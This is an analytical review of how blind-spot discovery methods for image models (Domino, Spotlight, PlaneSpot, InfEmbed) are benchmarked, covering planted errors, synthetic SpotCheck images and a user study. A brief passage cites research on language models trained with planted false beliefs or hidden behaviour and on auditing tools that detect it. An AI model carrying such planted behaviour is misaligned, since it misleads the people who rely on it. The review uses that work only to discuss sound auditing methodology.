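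On rare subclasses and noisy labels in natural images, Domino had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639 (95% confidence interval 0.617 to 0.660), which was 105% higher than the next-best algorithm, GEORGE, at about 0.31. All the algorithms that use an embedding received the same one, so this is good evidence that the way Domino uses labels and predictions helps it detect errors with these two causes.

On correlations in natural images, however, ConfusionSDM beat Domino. It also did well on correlations in the X-ray and EEG data. The invented necktie dataset shows how this can happen. Suppose the model raises a false alarm for 250 of the 500 people with glasses and no necktie, and for 45 of the 4,500 people with neither:

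| People without neckties | Photographs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With glasses | 500 | 250 |
| Without glasses | 4,500 | 45 |
| Total | 5,000 | 295 |

About 85% of the false alarms show people with glasses. Picking ten false alarms at random would therefore give an average precision-at-10 of about 0.85, without using any information about what is in the photographs. A strong correlation concentrates the model's mistakes in the planted group, so a method can find that group with very little searching.

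Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong. This seems right, although someone would still have to look through the false alarms and notice the glasses. The baseline can't describe a group or separate two causes of false alarms. But Domino is much more complicated, and its extra steps did not improve the precision of its best group on these tests.

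Correlations account for 706 of the benchmark's 1,235 configurations, or 57%, so an average over all the configurations depends mostly on the type of error for which a simple baseline works well. The separate results for rare subclasses, which were generally the hardest type to find, are more useful to a developer who suspects that a model fails on one. Errors were also especially hard to find when the planted cause was weak. The Stanford summary is again incomplete, because it gives the 105% improvement without specifying that the figure applies only to rare subclasses and noisy labels in natural images.

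The overall figure of 36% is also difficult to interpret because Eyuboglu and colleagues define success as precision above a threshold β but don't give the value they used. If they required seven correct images out of ten, 36% would be a better result than if they required five. Other researchers can compare their precision-at-10 with the published averages, but they can't reproduce the 36% from the definition alone.

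### How often did Domino name the error?

For natural images, the team also checked whether the name of the planted group, or a synonym, came first or in the top ten when Domino ranked its candidate phrases:

| Planted cause | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Misleading correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These results are impressive because the list has thousands of phrases, and random guessing would almost never put the right name first. The abstract gives only one figure, 35%, which matches the result for rare subclasses. The top-ten figures are higher, but a user who doesn't know the answer would have to work out which of the ten phrases is correct.

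The test also somewhat favored Domino, because the planted groups in ImageNet have names from its class hierarchy and each candidate phrase for ImageNet contained one common word. The ImageNet results therefore don't show whether Domino could describe a blind spot defined by two features, such as elephants with people.

The team gives examples for medical data instead of success rates. In three EEG configurations, the models did poorly on young patients, and Domino matched the groups it found to neurologists' reports that mentioned young age. These examples show that the approach can work on data other than photographs, but not how often.

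### The public version, dcbench

The team released part of the collection in dcbench, a benchmark for work on data, so that others could test new methods without training hundreds of models. dcbench also includes other tasks, such as cleaning a dataset on a limited budget.

According to dcbench's *Tasks*, each slice discovery problem comes with the images, a trained model, its saved predictions for the validation and test data, and two sets of embeddings, one from the model itself and one from CLIP. Researchers can therefore start with the same predictions and compare clustering algorithms on identical inputs, which solves some of the problems that make published results hard to compare. The documentation lists labels for the planted groups only for the test data.

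Stanford AI Lab announced the release of 984 models, the same number as the natural-image configurations in the paper. Yu and colleagues later found 886 configurations in the public repository:

| Planted cause | Source | In the paper | In dcbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | CelebA | 520 | 520 |
| Rare subclass | ImageNet | 177 | 118 |
| Noisy labels | ImageNet | 287 | 248 |
| Total | | 984 | 886 |

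dcbench includes all the correlation configurations, so the 98 missing ones are rare subclasses and noisy labels. Correlations make up 59% of dcbench, so it is even more important to report the three types separately. The type of error is also tied to the source of the images. If a method does better on correlations than on rare subclasses, this could be because correlations are easier to find or because faces are easier to group than the varied pictures in ImageNet. The public set leaves out the X-ray and EEG configurations, so a good score on dcbench gives little information about medical data.

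Many configurations list more than one planted group, and Yu and colleagues also found that the model performed better on a number of these groups than it did overall. Such groups can't be blind spots, because a group whose accuracy is 10 points lower than on everything else must also be below the overall average. The designers may have kept configurations in which only one group met the 10-point rule, but the published description is unclear on this.

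A score that includes these groups penalises a method for missing errors that don't exist. Yu and colleagues avoided this by using only the worst-performing group in each configuration. Two papers could therefore both report precision-at-10 on dcbench but score different sets of blind spots.

Some attempts to plant an error failed, which isn't surprising given Plumb and colleagues' results on synthetic datasets. When they mislabelled 30% of the images in each intended blind spot, the highest rate of label noise in Domino's framework, the models learned all the intended errors in only 5 of 50 configurations. That number rose to 36 when they mislabelled 50%, and to all 50 when they mislabelled every image in the blind spot. Real photographs may behave differently, but researchers need to check that a model has learned the error in each planted group before they use that group as a correct answer.

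### Can the designers of a method test it fairly?

The people who designed this framework also designed Domino, the method that performed best. This doesn't make the results wrong, but some of their choices may have helped Domino. They defined every blind spot by an existing label. Labels are words, so an embedding trained with text is likely to separate such groups well. The choice is reasonable because a blind spot has to be nameable, but the tests therefore exclude unlabelled groups that people could recognise only after seeing them.

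Using recommended settings is reasonable, but different settings for the competing methods might have narrowed Domino's lead. The team ran Spotlight with its recommended minimum region size of 2% of the validation data. The smallest rare subclasses made up only about 1% of their own class, so Spotlight had to return a region at least twice as large as the blind spot. Precision-at-10 reduces this disadvantage, because the ten images nearest the region's centre could still belong to the blind spot.

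However, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave the competing algorithms the same strong embeddings that Domino used, published the results that went against their own method, and released the code. In a 2025 rerun on dcbench, Yu and colleagues also found that Domino had higher precision than Spotlight. Their result is more convincing than a repeat by Domino's designers would have been, because they were promoting a different method.

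The narrow confidence intervals, which are based on a large number of configurations, probably understate the uncertainty about how a method would do on a new kind of blind spot. The configurations all come from four datasets, and the team used five strengths of the planted causes, so many configurations probably involve the same attributes at different strengths. A method that recognises glasses easily will tend to do well on all the configurations that involve glasses.

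Plumb and colleagues also object that benchmarks like this one test only models with a single planted blind spot, which may make methods look better than they are. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that many public configurations list several groups. The two teams may be counting differently, since one planted correlation produces two groups (neckties without glasses and glasses without neckties).

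Their other criticism, that the framework can't be used to count false alarms, is harder to answer, because the list of blind spots is incomplete, as in other tests on real photographs. Eyuboglu and colleagues could in principle have counted false alarms with the simulated predictions, whose errors outside the planted group are random, but they scored those tests only by precision-at-10.

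## What can be measured when every error of a model is known?

Researchers can count a discovery method's false alarms only if they know every blind spot of the model under test, and nobody can list them all for a model trained on photographs. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods using Synthetic Images* by making their own images. Their framework, SpotCheck, which they expanded in 2023, generates pictures of simple shapes and trains networks to make particular mistakes on them. They can then compare the groups of images that a discovery method reports with the full list of mistakes.

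SpotCheck builds on an earlier benchmark by two of the same researchers. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) tests tools that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. Nobody knew which parts real networks relied on, so the team generated images and labels that would lead a network to use a chosen cue, and checked that it did.

### Drawing the images

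Every SpotCheck picture has a background and may contain squares, rectangles, circles or text. Each feature has two possible values:

| Part of the picture | Features |
|---|---|
| Background | White or grey; plain or speckled |
| Square | Absent or present; normal or small; blue or orange; plain or striped; one or two squares |
| Rectangle, circle, text | Absent or present; normal or small; blue or orange; plain or striped |

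For each dataset, a program picks one to three kinds of object besides the square and lets six to eight features vary. Each varying feature takes either of its two values with equal probability, and the other features stay fixed. The program places the objects at random, without overlap.

With eight varying features that each have two values, a dataset contains at most 2⁸ = 256 kinds of picture, ignoring where the objects lie. A description of a group can require either value of a feature or leave the feature out, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions, few enough for a computer to check them all easily.

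SpotCheck defines each blind spot by a list of five to seven features and their values. An image belongs to the blind spot if it matches the whole list. For example, one list requires a speckled background, a square, orange as the square's colour, stripes on the square, and text. Also requiring the text to be orange would make the blind spot more specific and about half as large. Among 10,000 images, a blind spot with five features would contain roughly 312, and one with seven roughly 78.

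The program makes sure each list describes something possible, so a list that mentions a circle's colour must also require a circle. It can also use one feature it works out from the finished picture, which is whether the square lies above or below the middle.

For each dataset, Plumb and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a small network that Domino's designers also used, to decide whether a picture contains a square. In the training and validation data, the label is wrong for every image in a blind spot and right for every other image. Training therefore pairs orange striped squares on speckled backgrounds, with text nearby, with the label "no square", and the network learns to give that answer. The test labels are all correct, so that answer counts as an error in testing.

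### Two correct lists of the same errors

Even with full control over the images, a benchmark can reject a correct answer. The earlier example of circles and stripes shows how. Suppose a test set has 400 images, each feature appears in half of them independently, and the network fails whenever it sees either one:

| | No stripes | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| No circle | 100 images, all right | 100 images, all wrong |
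| Circle | 100 images, all wrong | 100 images, all wrong |

The benchmark might list the blind spots as "circles" (200 images) and "stripes without circles" (100 images). A method might return "stripes" (200 images) and "circles without stripes" (100 images). Both lists describe the same 300 failures, but the method's discovery rate is again 0 at thresholds of 0.8.

The difficulty comes from the 100 images with both features, which could be grouped with either the circles or the stripes. A method that returned each of the three failing cells as a separate group would get a perfect score whichever list the benchmark used, because the score allows several groups to cover one blind spot. Without some safeguard, the benchmark would therefore reward methods for dividing the failures as finely as possible.

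Plumb and colleagues prevent the problem by requiring the lists for any two blind spots to share at least two features and give them different values. With only circles and stripes as features, this leaves two possible pairs. The network can fail on images with both features and images with neither, or on images with only circles and images with only stripes. No set of three blind spots would satisfy the rule.

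Blind spots that differ in only one feature lie next to each other in the table, so a method could move the border between them and still describe the same failures. The rule prevents this because when two blind spots differ in two features, any single list of features that fits images from both must also fit some images that the network gets right. A group that merges the two blind spots is therefore a mistake.

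But the rule limits which blind spots can appear together. Each blind spot the program adds must differ from all the earlier ones, which requires more features and leaves fewer choices. The team notes that larger sets of blind spots are therefore less varied. They chose ranges of six to eight varying features and five to seven features per blind spot so that every combination of these numbers was possible with up to three blind spots.

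### Four ways to plant an error

Mislabelling every image in a group is a drastic way to cause errors, so the team also tried gentler ways on 50 separate configurations. They counted a success only if the network learned all its intended blind spots:

| Treatment of the group during training | Successes out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Every label wrong | 50 |
| Each label wrong with a probability of 50% | 36 |
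| Each label wrong with a probability of 30% | 5 |
| No images from the group | 0 |

The low success rate at 30% makes sense because seven in ten labels are still right, so a network that learns the most common answer for the group will be right on new images. At 50%, the labels in the group contain no information about the correct answer, so the network's predictions are either random or based on what it learned from other images.

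Leaving the group out of the training data probably failed to cause errors because each of the group's features appeared in other training pictures. The network could learn about orange squares from pictures with plain backgrounds, and about speckled backgrounds from pictures with blue squares. With shapes this simple, it was unlikely to fail when the two first appeared together.

Gaps in the training data can cause errors if they are wide enough. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) trained a network to recognise three shapes but showed it only a few of the 40 possible orientations. Each shape also always appeared at a particular horizontal position in the training images. The network classified 49.9% of a balanced test set correctly, which rose to 79.0% after further training on images chosen to fill both gaps. The misleading position probably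 caused some of the original errors, but accuracy dropped more for unseen orientations than for any other feature. This doesn't conflict with the SpotCheck result, because SpotCheck left out only combinations of feature values, while Sarkar left out whole values.

Sarkar's experiment also raises doubt about whether researchers who plant errors in a model know all of its errors. Sarkar used a statistical test to see which features affected the network's loss on balanced data. The test detected both planted problems, but also an effect of the shape's size, which Sarkar hadn't tampered with. Size had a stronger effect than horizontal position. A feature can affect the loss without causing a blind spot, and SpotCheck's task is simpler. Still, SpotCheck's list is complete only if the network is correct nearly everywhere outside the planted groups, and researchers who reuse the framework should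 check this for each network.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not represent how blind spots arise in practice, since a real training set is unlikely to have the wrong label on every image in a group. They chose it because it was the most reliable method they tried. Wrong labels concentrate in some real groups, such as foreign street signs, but usually only some of the labels in the group are wrong.

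Natural blind spots also tend to have less distinct edges than those in SpotCheck. One model trained on ordinary photographs had lower confidence on baseball gloves when the picture showed people but no baseball field. Its confidence fell gradually as images became more like this group, and it was also low on similar images that did show a field. In SpotCheck, changing one feature takes an image out of the blind spot, and its training label changes from wrong to right.

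Full mislabelling may also make a blind spot unusually easy to find in the network's embedding. To output "no square" for one exact combination of features, the network has to detect that combination, so its embedding probably separates those images from the rest. A network that fails on a group because it was trained on too few examples does not need to separate that group. This difference would favour Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which search the tested network's embedding.

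Research on ordinary software suggests that such differences can change which method does best. *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) compared tools that direct programmers to faulty lines of code. Dynamic slicing, which traces the lines that affected a wrong result, did worse on artificial faults than tools that use statistics from passing and failing runs, but better on real faults. A tool's effectiveness on artificial faults did not predict its effectiveness on real ones.

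Making planted errors look natural to people may not solve this. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) used a language model to insert bugs into programs and found no evidence that experts could reliably tell them from natural bugs, but an algorithm can exploit patterns that people miss. Planting can also leave an accidental clue that makes a test too easy. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained language models to accept invented facts. Because of quirks in the training documents, asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed what had been planted.

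*How to train your model organism* (2026), a paper on language models with planted behaviour, recommends checking whether a model has kept its general abilities as well as whether the behaviour is present. A model that lost those abilities when the behaviour was planted is a poor guide to normally trained models. For SpotCheck, the equivalent check would be to compare each network's embedding and accuracy outside the blind spots with those of a network trained on correct labels.

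Researchers can also plant errors in more than one way and check whether the ranking of methods changes. *AuditBench* (2026) does this for tools that look for hidden behaviour in language models, comparing them across several training set-ups. A similar test could be run in SpotCheck with the 36 configurations in which 50% label noise worked. If PlaneSpot still ranked first, its lead would be less likely to depend on full mislabelling.

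### The main experiment

The team generated 100 configurations, each with one to three blind spots, and ran four discovery methods on them. Every method could return up to ten groups, and the team set the precision and recall thresholds at 0.8. The averages, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | Barlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery rate | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.64 (0.04) | 0.43 (0.04) |
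| False discovery rate | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.01) |

PlaneSpot had the highest discovery rate. Its lead over Spotlight is only 6 points and could be due to chance, but its leads over Domino and Barlow are too large to be due to chance. The same team designed both SpotCheck and PlaneSpot, so this result needs the same caution as Domino's success on a benchmark made by Domino's designers.

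Barlow and PlaneSpot have the same false discovery rate, but this doesn't make them equally trustworthy. The rate excludes configurations in which a method covered no blind spots. Because Barlow found fewer than half of the blind spots on average, its rate probably comes from fewer and easier configurations.

A later team reported a higher discovery rate with a different kind of embedding. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test images by which training images affected the network's predictions on them. Their method, InfEmbed, starts from an estimate of how much the loss on a test image *z* would change if the network had never seen a training image *z′*:

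*I*(*z′*, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z′*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Each gradient ∇*L* measures how a small change in the network's weights would affect the loss on one image, and *H* describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. Calculating this for every pair of training and test images would give each test image a list of values as long as the training set. InfEmbed therefore compresses the list into about 100 numbers per image and clusters those with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.

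Wang and colleagues consider a group coherent if its errors share a cause in the training data, rather than a description. In one of their ImageNet groups, the model misclassified both vine snakes and analogue clocks. To find a cause, the team looked for the images with the most harmful influence on the group, using the test images as a stand-in for the training images. The images they found all contained a clock hand, which resembles a snake. The errors may well have one cause, but a person who saw only the snakes and clocks would struggle to name the group.

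InfEmbed had a discovery rate of 0.91 on SpotCheck and a false discovery rate of 0.15. Two other clustering algorithms gave similar discovery rates with the same embedding (0.92 and 0.89), which suggests that the embedding matters more here than the clustering algorithm.

The comparison with PlaneSpot's 0.85 is doubtful. Wang and colleagues used datasets with four varying features, while the original experiment used six to eight and defined its blind spots by five to seven. Their discovery rates for the four older methods are identical to those Plumb and colleagues published, so they probably copied them instead of running the methods on the new datasets. InfEmbed's lead is also smaller than its standard error of 0.09. The standard error of 0.62 they give for the false discovery rate is presumably a misprint, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard error that large.

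SpotCheck may also suit InfEmbed particularly well. The network fails on orange striped squares because specific training images of them were mislabeled, and InfEmbed is designed to detect this kind of link between training images and errors. It would have fewer such links to detect if the errors came from a lack of training images.

### Which blind spots are hardest to find?

Because the program chooses the blind spots at random, the team could check what made them harder to find. All four methods had lower discovery rates and higher false discovery rates on networks with two or three blind spots than on networks with one. A method can't merge blind spots when a network has only one, so benchmarks that use such networks miss this kind of failure. Developers rarely know how many blind spots a model has and have no reason to expect only one.

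Every method except Spotlight also had more difficulty finding specific blind spots. In SpotCheck, a more specific blind spot is nearly always rarer, because each extra feature halves the number of images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a complicated description from the effect of having few examples. A photograph collection could separate them, because how rare a group is there need not depend on how long its description is.

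Spotlight's exception depends partly on its settings. Its average discovery rate on the configurations used for tuning was the same whether the minimum region size was 1% or 2% of the data, but the two settings differed in how well they found blind spots of different specificity. A developer who saw only the average would miss this difference. A single model can have both broad and narrow blind spots, so one setting may not be best for finding all of them.

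Barlow, Spotlight and Domino, but not PlaneSpot, were also less likely to find a blind spot if its definition included whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. Spotlight and PlaneSpot start from the same embedding, so a lack of information about position in that embedding can't explain the difference between them. A more likely explanation is that PlaneSpot reduces the embedding to two dimensions and divides up all the images, while Spotlight searches the full embedding for round regions with a high loss.

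This finding suggests that benchmarks that use only one type of feature can miss a method's weaknesses. If all the blind spots in a test involve colour or the presence of an object, the test will not show that a method has trouble with position. In both medical images and street scenes, a model's errors could plausibly depend on where something is.

### Methods merge separate blind spots

To find out why methods failed, Plumb and colleagues looked at the blind spots that each method had not covered and traced what had happened to every image in them. They averaged the results over the configurations in which the method missed at least one blind spot:

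| Method | Not returned | In a correct group | In a group that merges blind spots | In a group with too many unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |

(Each image belongs in exactly one column, but Spotlight's figures add up to only 96%, which is more than rounding can explain.)

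For every method, merging accounts for at least a third of the images. A user looking at a merged group might see, for example, orange striped squares and small blue squares together. The user might conclude that the network has trouble with squares in general, or find no pattern at all.

The methods also miss blind spots in different ways. When Spotlight fails, it has usually found part of the blind spot, with 46% of the images in correct groups on average, whereas PlaneSpot has found none of it. A lower recall threshold would probably raise Spotlight's discovery rate and have little effect on PlaneSpot's. PlaneSpot would benefit more from a lower precision threshold, which would accept groups with more unrelated images. Changing the thresholds could therefore change the ranking, especially since the methods' scores are so close.

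A method might merge two blind spots because its embedding already mixes them, in which case no clustering algorithm could separate them. To check this, PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps were inspected for the ten configurations with the most merging. In eight of them, a person could easily see the blind spots as separate areas, so the merging happened in the clustering step rather than in the embedding.

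The team concludes that the discovery methods, not the embeddings, cause the merging. The evidence for this is good for PlaneSpot, though it comes from only ten configurations, and weaker for the other methods. Domino, for instance, uses CLIP's embedding, and the inspection does not show whether CLIP separates these blind spots.

PlaneSpot's rule for choosing the number of clusters may be part of the problem, because it adds a penalty for every parameter. This explanation fits another experiment, in which the team varied the number of dimensions in PlaneSpot's map on 50 separate configurations. The discovery rate was 0.85 with two dimensions and 0.86 with four, but fell to 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen. If a cluster can be an oval of any shape, and confidence is included as an extra column, describing the cluster's centre and shape takes 9 numbers with two map dimensions and 170 with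 sixteen. Each extra cluster then adds a much larger penalty, so the rule will tend to choose fewer clusters and merge more blind spots. The team didn't report how often merging occurred at each size, which would have tested this directly.

A useful map apparently has to preserve each image's neighbours as well as have few dimensions. The discovery rate was 0.70 with a two-dimensional map made using PCA. It was 0.86 with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together, and about the same with scvis, PlaneSpot's usual technique.

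Barlow was the only method that lost more images to groups with unrelated members than to merging. Plumb and colleagues take this and its low discovery rate as signs that decision trees of this kind are not promising. A tree that splits on one number at a time may well need many splits to isolate a combination of five to seven features. However, Barlow also uses features from a separate network, and these may represent the shapes badly. A fairer test of decision trees would give Barlow the same embedding as PlaneSpot.

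The team also suggests that methods should divide up the whole dataset, because only Spotlight left out a noticeable share of the images in missed blind spots. But that share was 13%, much smaller than the 33% it lost to merging, and Spotlight still found more blind spots than Domino or Barlow. Returning every image also gives users more to look through. The case for separating blind spots better is therefore stronger than the case for returning every image.

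### What a partial list would hide

Most of this analysis depends on having the full list of blind spots. Suppose a method returns a group of 50 images, of which 25 come from a planted error and 25 don't, and the network fails on all 50. In SpotCheck, researchers can look up the other 25. If they belong to a second blind spot, the method has merged two problems, and if they are scattered mistakes, it has included noise. With a model trained on photographs, the 25 images might belong to a blind spot that nobody has listed, so researchers can't tell which fault the method has.

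The same uncertainty affects experiments on the number of blind spots. If two photograph models each already have five unknown blind spots, a researcher who plants one more in the first and three more in the second is comparing six with eight. Any effect of the number would then be harder to detect.

Synthetic images make this control possible, but they are very unlike the images that developers work with. Plumb and colleagues argue that a method that does poorly on synthetic images will probably do poorly on real ones, while success on synthetic images guarantees little. The second claim is a sensible caution, but the first is less certain. Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when the team replaced its CLIP embedding with the tested network's own. CLIP learned from pictures and text on the web, so Domino's original score may be due more to CLIP's trouble with drawings of squares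 than to a weakness that would also appear on photographs.

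## How can methods be judged on errors that nobody planted?

Most of the scores so far depend on a list of the model's blind spots, which researchers usually have only because they planted the errors. Without a list, a person can look at a reported group and write down what the model seems to get wrong, and researchers can then measure the model's accuracy on images that fit the description. Johnson and colleagues tested Domino and PlaneSpot this way in 2023. People's descriptions were true 61% of the time when written from the two methods' groups, compared with 35% when written from random errors.

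### From a group of images to a testable claim

A written description of where a model underperforms is a hypothesis, and Johnson and colleagues check it with a simple formula. Let *D* be all the test images of one class, such as stop signs, and let Φ be the images in *D* that fit the description. The performance gap is

Gap(*f*, Φ) = (accuracy of *f* on *D*) − (accuracy of *f* on Φ),

and the hypothesis is correct if the gap is larger than a threshold τ. The team set τ at 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

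Suppose a detector finds 800 of 1,000 stop signs, and 50 of the 1,000 photographs show snow. If the detector finds 25 of the snowy signs, its accuracy on them is 50%, which is 30 points below its overall accuracy, so the hypothesis "stop signs in snow" is correct. If it finds 35 of them, the gap is only 10 points and the hypothesis is wrong. The 15 missed signs, viewed on their own, would still make the hypothesis look convincing until someone checked the other snowy photographs.

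This kind of check gives a method credit for finding real errors that nobody planted, and it tests the description a developer would act on. However, it can't show how many blind spots a method missed, so a method that reported the same true problem four times would get a perfect score.

### The user study

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, without trying to cause particular errors. They picked five kinds of object at random from those the network found at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each returned their top four groups. As a baseline, the team drew four more groups at random from the photographs in which the network had missed the object. This gave 60 groups, 20 from each source.

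The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the area. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, with a different kind of object for each source. They weren't told which source a group came from. For each group, they saw the top 20 images, with the network's mistakes outlined in red, and its accuracy on those images. They wrote one description, selected the images that fitted it, and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people described each group, which produced 180 hypotheses.

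In an early trial, participants often joined two ideas in one hypothesis, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The team then changed the instructions to require one idea per hypothesis, because papers on discovery methods assume that each group represents one problem. This made the hypotheses easier to check, but it may have forced some participants to leave out part of what they had noticed.

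To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test images of that object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, an image had to show a person, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. While sorting the images, they didn't know which source the hypothesis came from or how often the network was wrong. They dropped any hypothesis with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136 of the 180.

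| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Standard error | 6.8 points | 7.9 points | 6.7 points |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

Only Domino's gain over the baseline was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). PlaneSpot's 14-point lead over the baseline could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38), and Domino's lead over PlaneSpot narrowly missed the usual cutoff (*p* = 0.059). When the team varied τ from 0.1 to 0.4, Domino's gain over the baseline was significant every time, while PlaneSpot's was significant only at 0.3.

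These tests appear to treat every hypothesis as independent. But three people described each group, and all of a method's groups came from the same five kinds of object, so the *p*-values probably understate the uncertainty. Domino's lead over the baseline is probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test, but I wouldn't rely much on any other comparison.

If one problem causes many of a network's mistakes, a person can often spot it by looking at 20 random mistakes, without a discovery method. Domino's benefit should therefore be measured by the 38 points it adds to the baseline's 35%, not by its full 73%.

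### Clear groups can still mislead

Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot significantly easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the images. Researchers have often taken such coherence as a sign that a method works. Johnson and colleagues used only the groups from these two methods to test whether coherence predicts a correct hypothesis.

The number of fitting images was barely correlated with the size of the performance gap (0.08, *p* = 0.47) or with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, *p* = 0.60). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from these methods.

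This is probably because a method that looks for errors can leave out similar images that the network got right, as in the earlier example of zebras with people.

Descriptions fitted almost as many images for one method as for the other, so PlaneSpot and Domino would have scored about the same on a test of coherence alone. But their shares of correct hypotheses differed by 24 percentage points.

With only about 85 hypotheses, the study could easily have missed a true correlation as high as about 0.25. The two methods are also designed to return groups of similar images, so the study provides little evidence about groups with no common feature. The result is still good evidence against using coherence as a substitute for checking.

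### Three readers often see different problems

For the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the team also compared the three participants' descriptions. All three were equivalent for only 25% of the groups. In one of the clearer cases, all three participants decided that the network had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

How much people disagreed depends on what counts as equivalent. The instructions treated "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" as different because some images would fit only the second, though a developer might respond to both in the same way. But the team counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. The annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent, so requiring both to agree would have left only 26 of a possible 120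 pairs.

This makes it harder to score a discovery method by itself, because two readers may form different hypotheses from the same group, one true and one false. A benchmark that relies on a single reader, or on a single language model to describe groups, partly measures that reader or model. Johnson and colleagues suggest that disagreement could be useful in practice, because a team could discuss several explanations of a group. That seems right if the team then checks the explanations.

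### How much do the results depend on the checking?

The study started with 60 hypotheses from each source and excluded 44 in total, unevenly across the sources. The published percentages fit 32 correct hypotheses out of 44 for Domino, 20 out of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 out of 51 for random errors, so Domino lost about 16, PlaneSpot about 19 and random errors about 9. (The appendix lists slightly different counts, which add up to 138 instead of 136.) The discovery methods may have lost more because the descriptions of their groups were more specific, so fewer images fitted them.

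By these counts, Domino would lead the baseline by 53% to 45% even if all of Domino's excluded hypotheses were wrong and all of the baseline's were right. PlaneSpot's result is much less secure, because it would trail the baseline by 33% to 45% under the same assumptions.

A bigger problem is that, among the images that fit a description, CLIP tends to rank typical, unobstructed views highest, and these are easier for a network. The network found broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli images. To compensate, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP's top 100 images of the object, instead of the whole class, as the baseline for each hypothesis.

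This choice can determine whether a hypothesis counts as correct. Suppose the network finds 60% of the broccoli in the images CLIP returns for some description. The hypothesis passes if the comparison is with CLIP's top 100, where the network does 28 points better, but fails if it is with all the broccoli images, where the network does slightly worse.

The team therefore repeated the analysis in two other ways. One kept the same images for each hypothesis but compared them with the whole class. The other also changed the search, ranking images by whether they matched the full description better than the object's name alone. In a small trial, this search found more images that fitted the description, but the network did worse on them.

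| How the team measured the gap | All | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search, compared with CLIP's top 100 | 51% | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Original search, compared with the whole class | 37% | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Contrasting search, compared with the whole class | 68% | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The methods rank in the same order each time, and Domino's lead over the baseline is always significant, but the overall share of correct hypotheses ranges from 37% to 68%. The study therefore supports the claim that Domino helps more than looking at random errors. The figure of 73% is hard to interpret without the procedure that produced it. Using CLIP for the check may also have favoured Domino, which uses CLIP to form its groups.

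The check was also not entirely independent of the search, because both used the same held-out images. The images used to test a hypothesis could apparently include some the participant had already seen. Discovery methods choose images that the model often gets wrong, and the baseline showed only images it got wrong, so any overlap would make hypotheses look more accurate than they were. Using separate sets of images for the search and the check would avoid this.

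The participants and the task also limit how far the results apply. Students can easily recognise a giraffe, but a radiologist might see a pattern in X-rays that students would miss, or know that an apparent pattern is irrelevant. The study used one network and five familiar objects, so it can't show how often hypotheses would be correct in medicine.

### Gathering every example that fits

Several participants wanted to see more images so they could check their descriptions as they wrote them. A model could support this by labeling the whole dataset. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does this for text with a tool called SemSlicer. The user has to supply the hypothesis, so SemSlicer isn't a discovery method.

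Suppose a developer suspects that a filter for toxic comments wrongly flags comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. With SemSlicer, the developer enters the word "Muslim", and the tool turns it into the question "Is the text related to muslim?" A strong language model can label a few examples to show a smaller, cheaper model how to answer. The smaller model then answers yes or no for every comment, and the developer measures the filter's accuracy on those marked yes.

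Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups, from four datasets, whose members were already labelled. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of selected texts that belong to the group with the share of the group that the tool selected. The best version without human help averaged 71.6%, and a version in which a person edited the instructions averaged 75.9%. Scores varied widely between groups, with the automatic version reaching 97.0% for reviews of books but only 29.8% for comments that mention men. Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the original labels. The team checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had supposedly selected by mistake for four low-scoring groups, and judged that 24 did belong.

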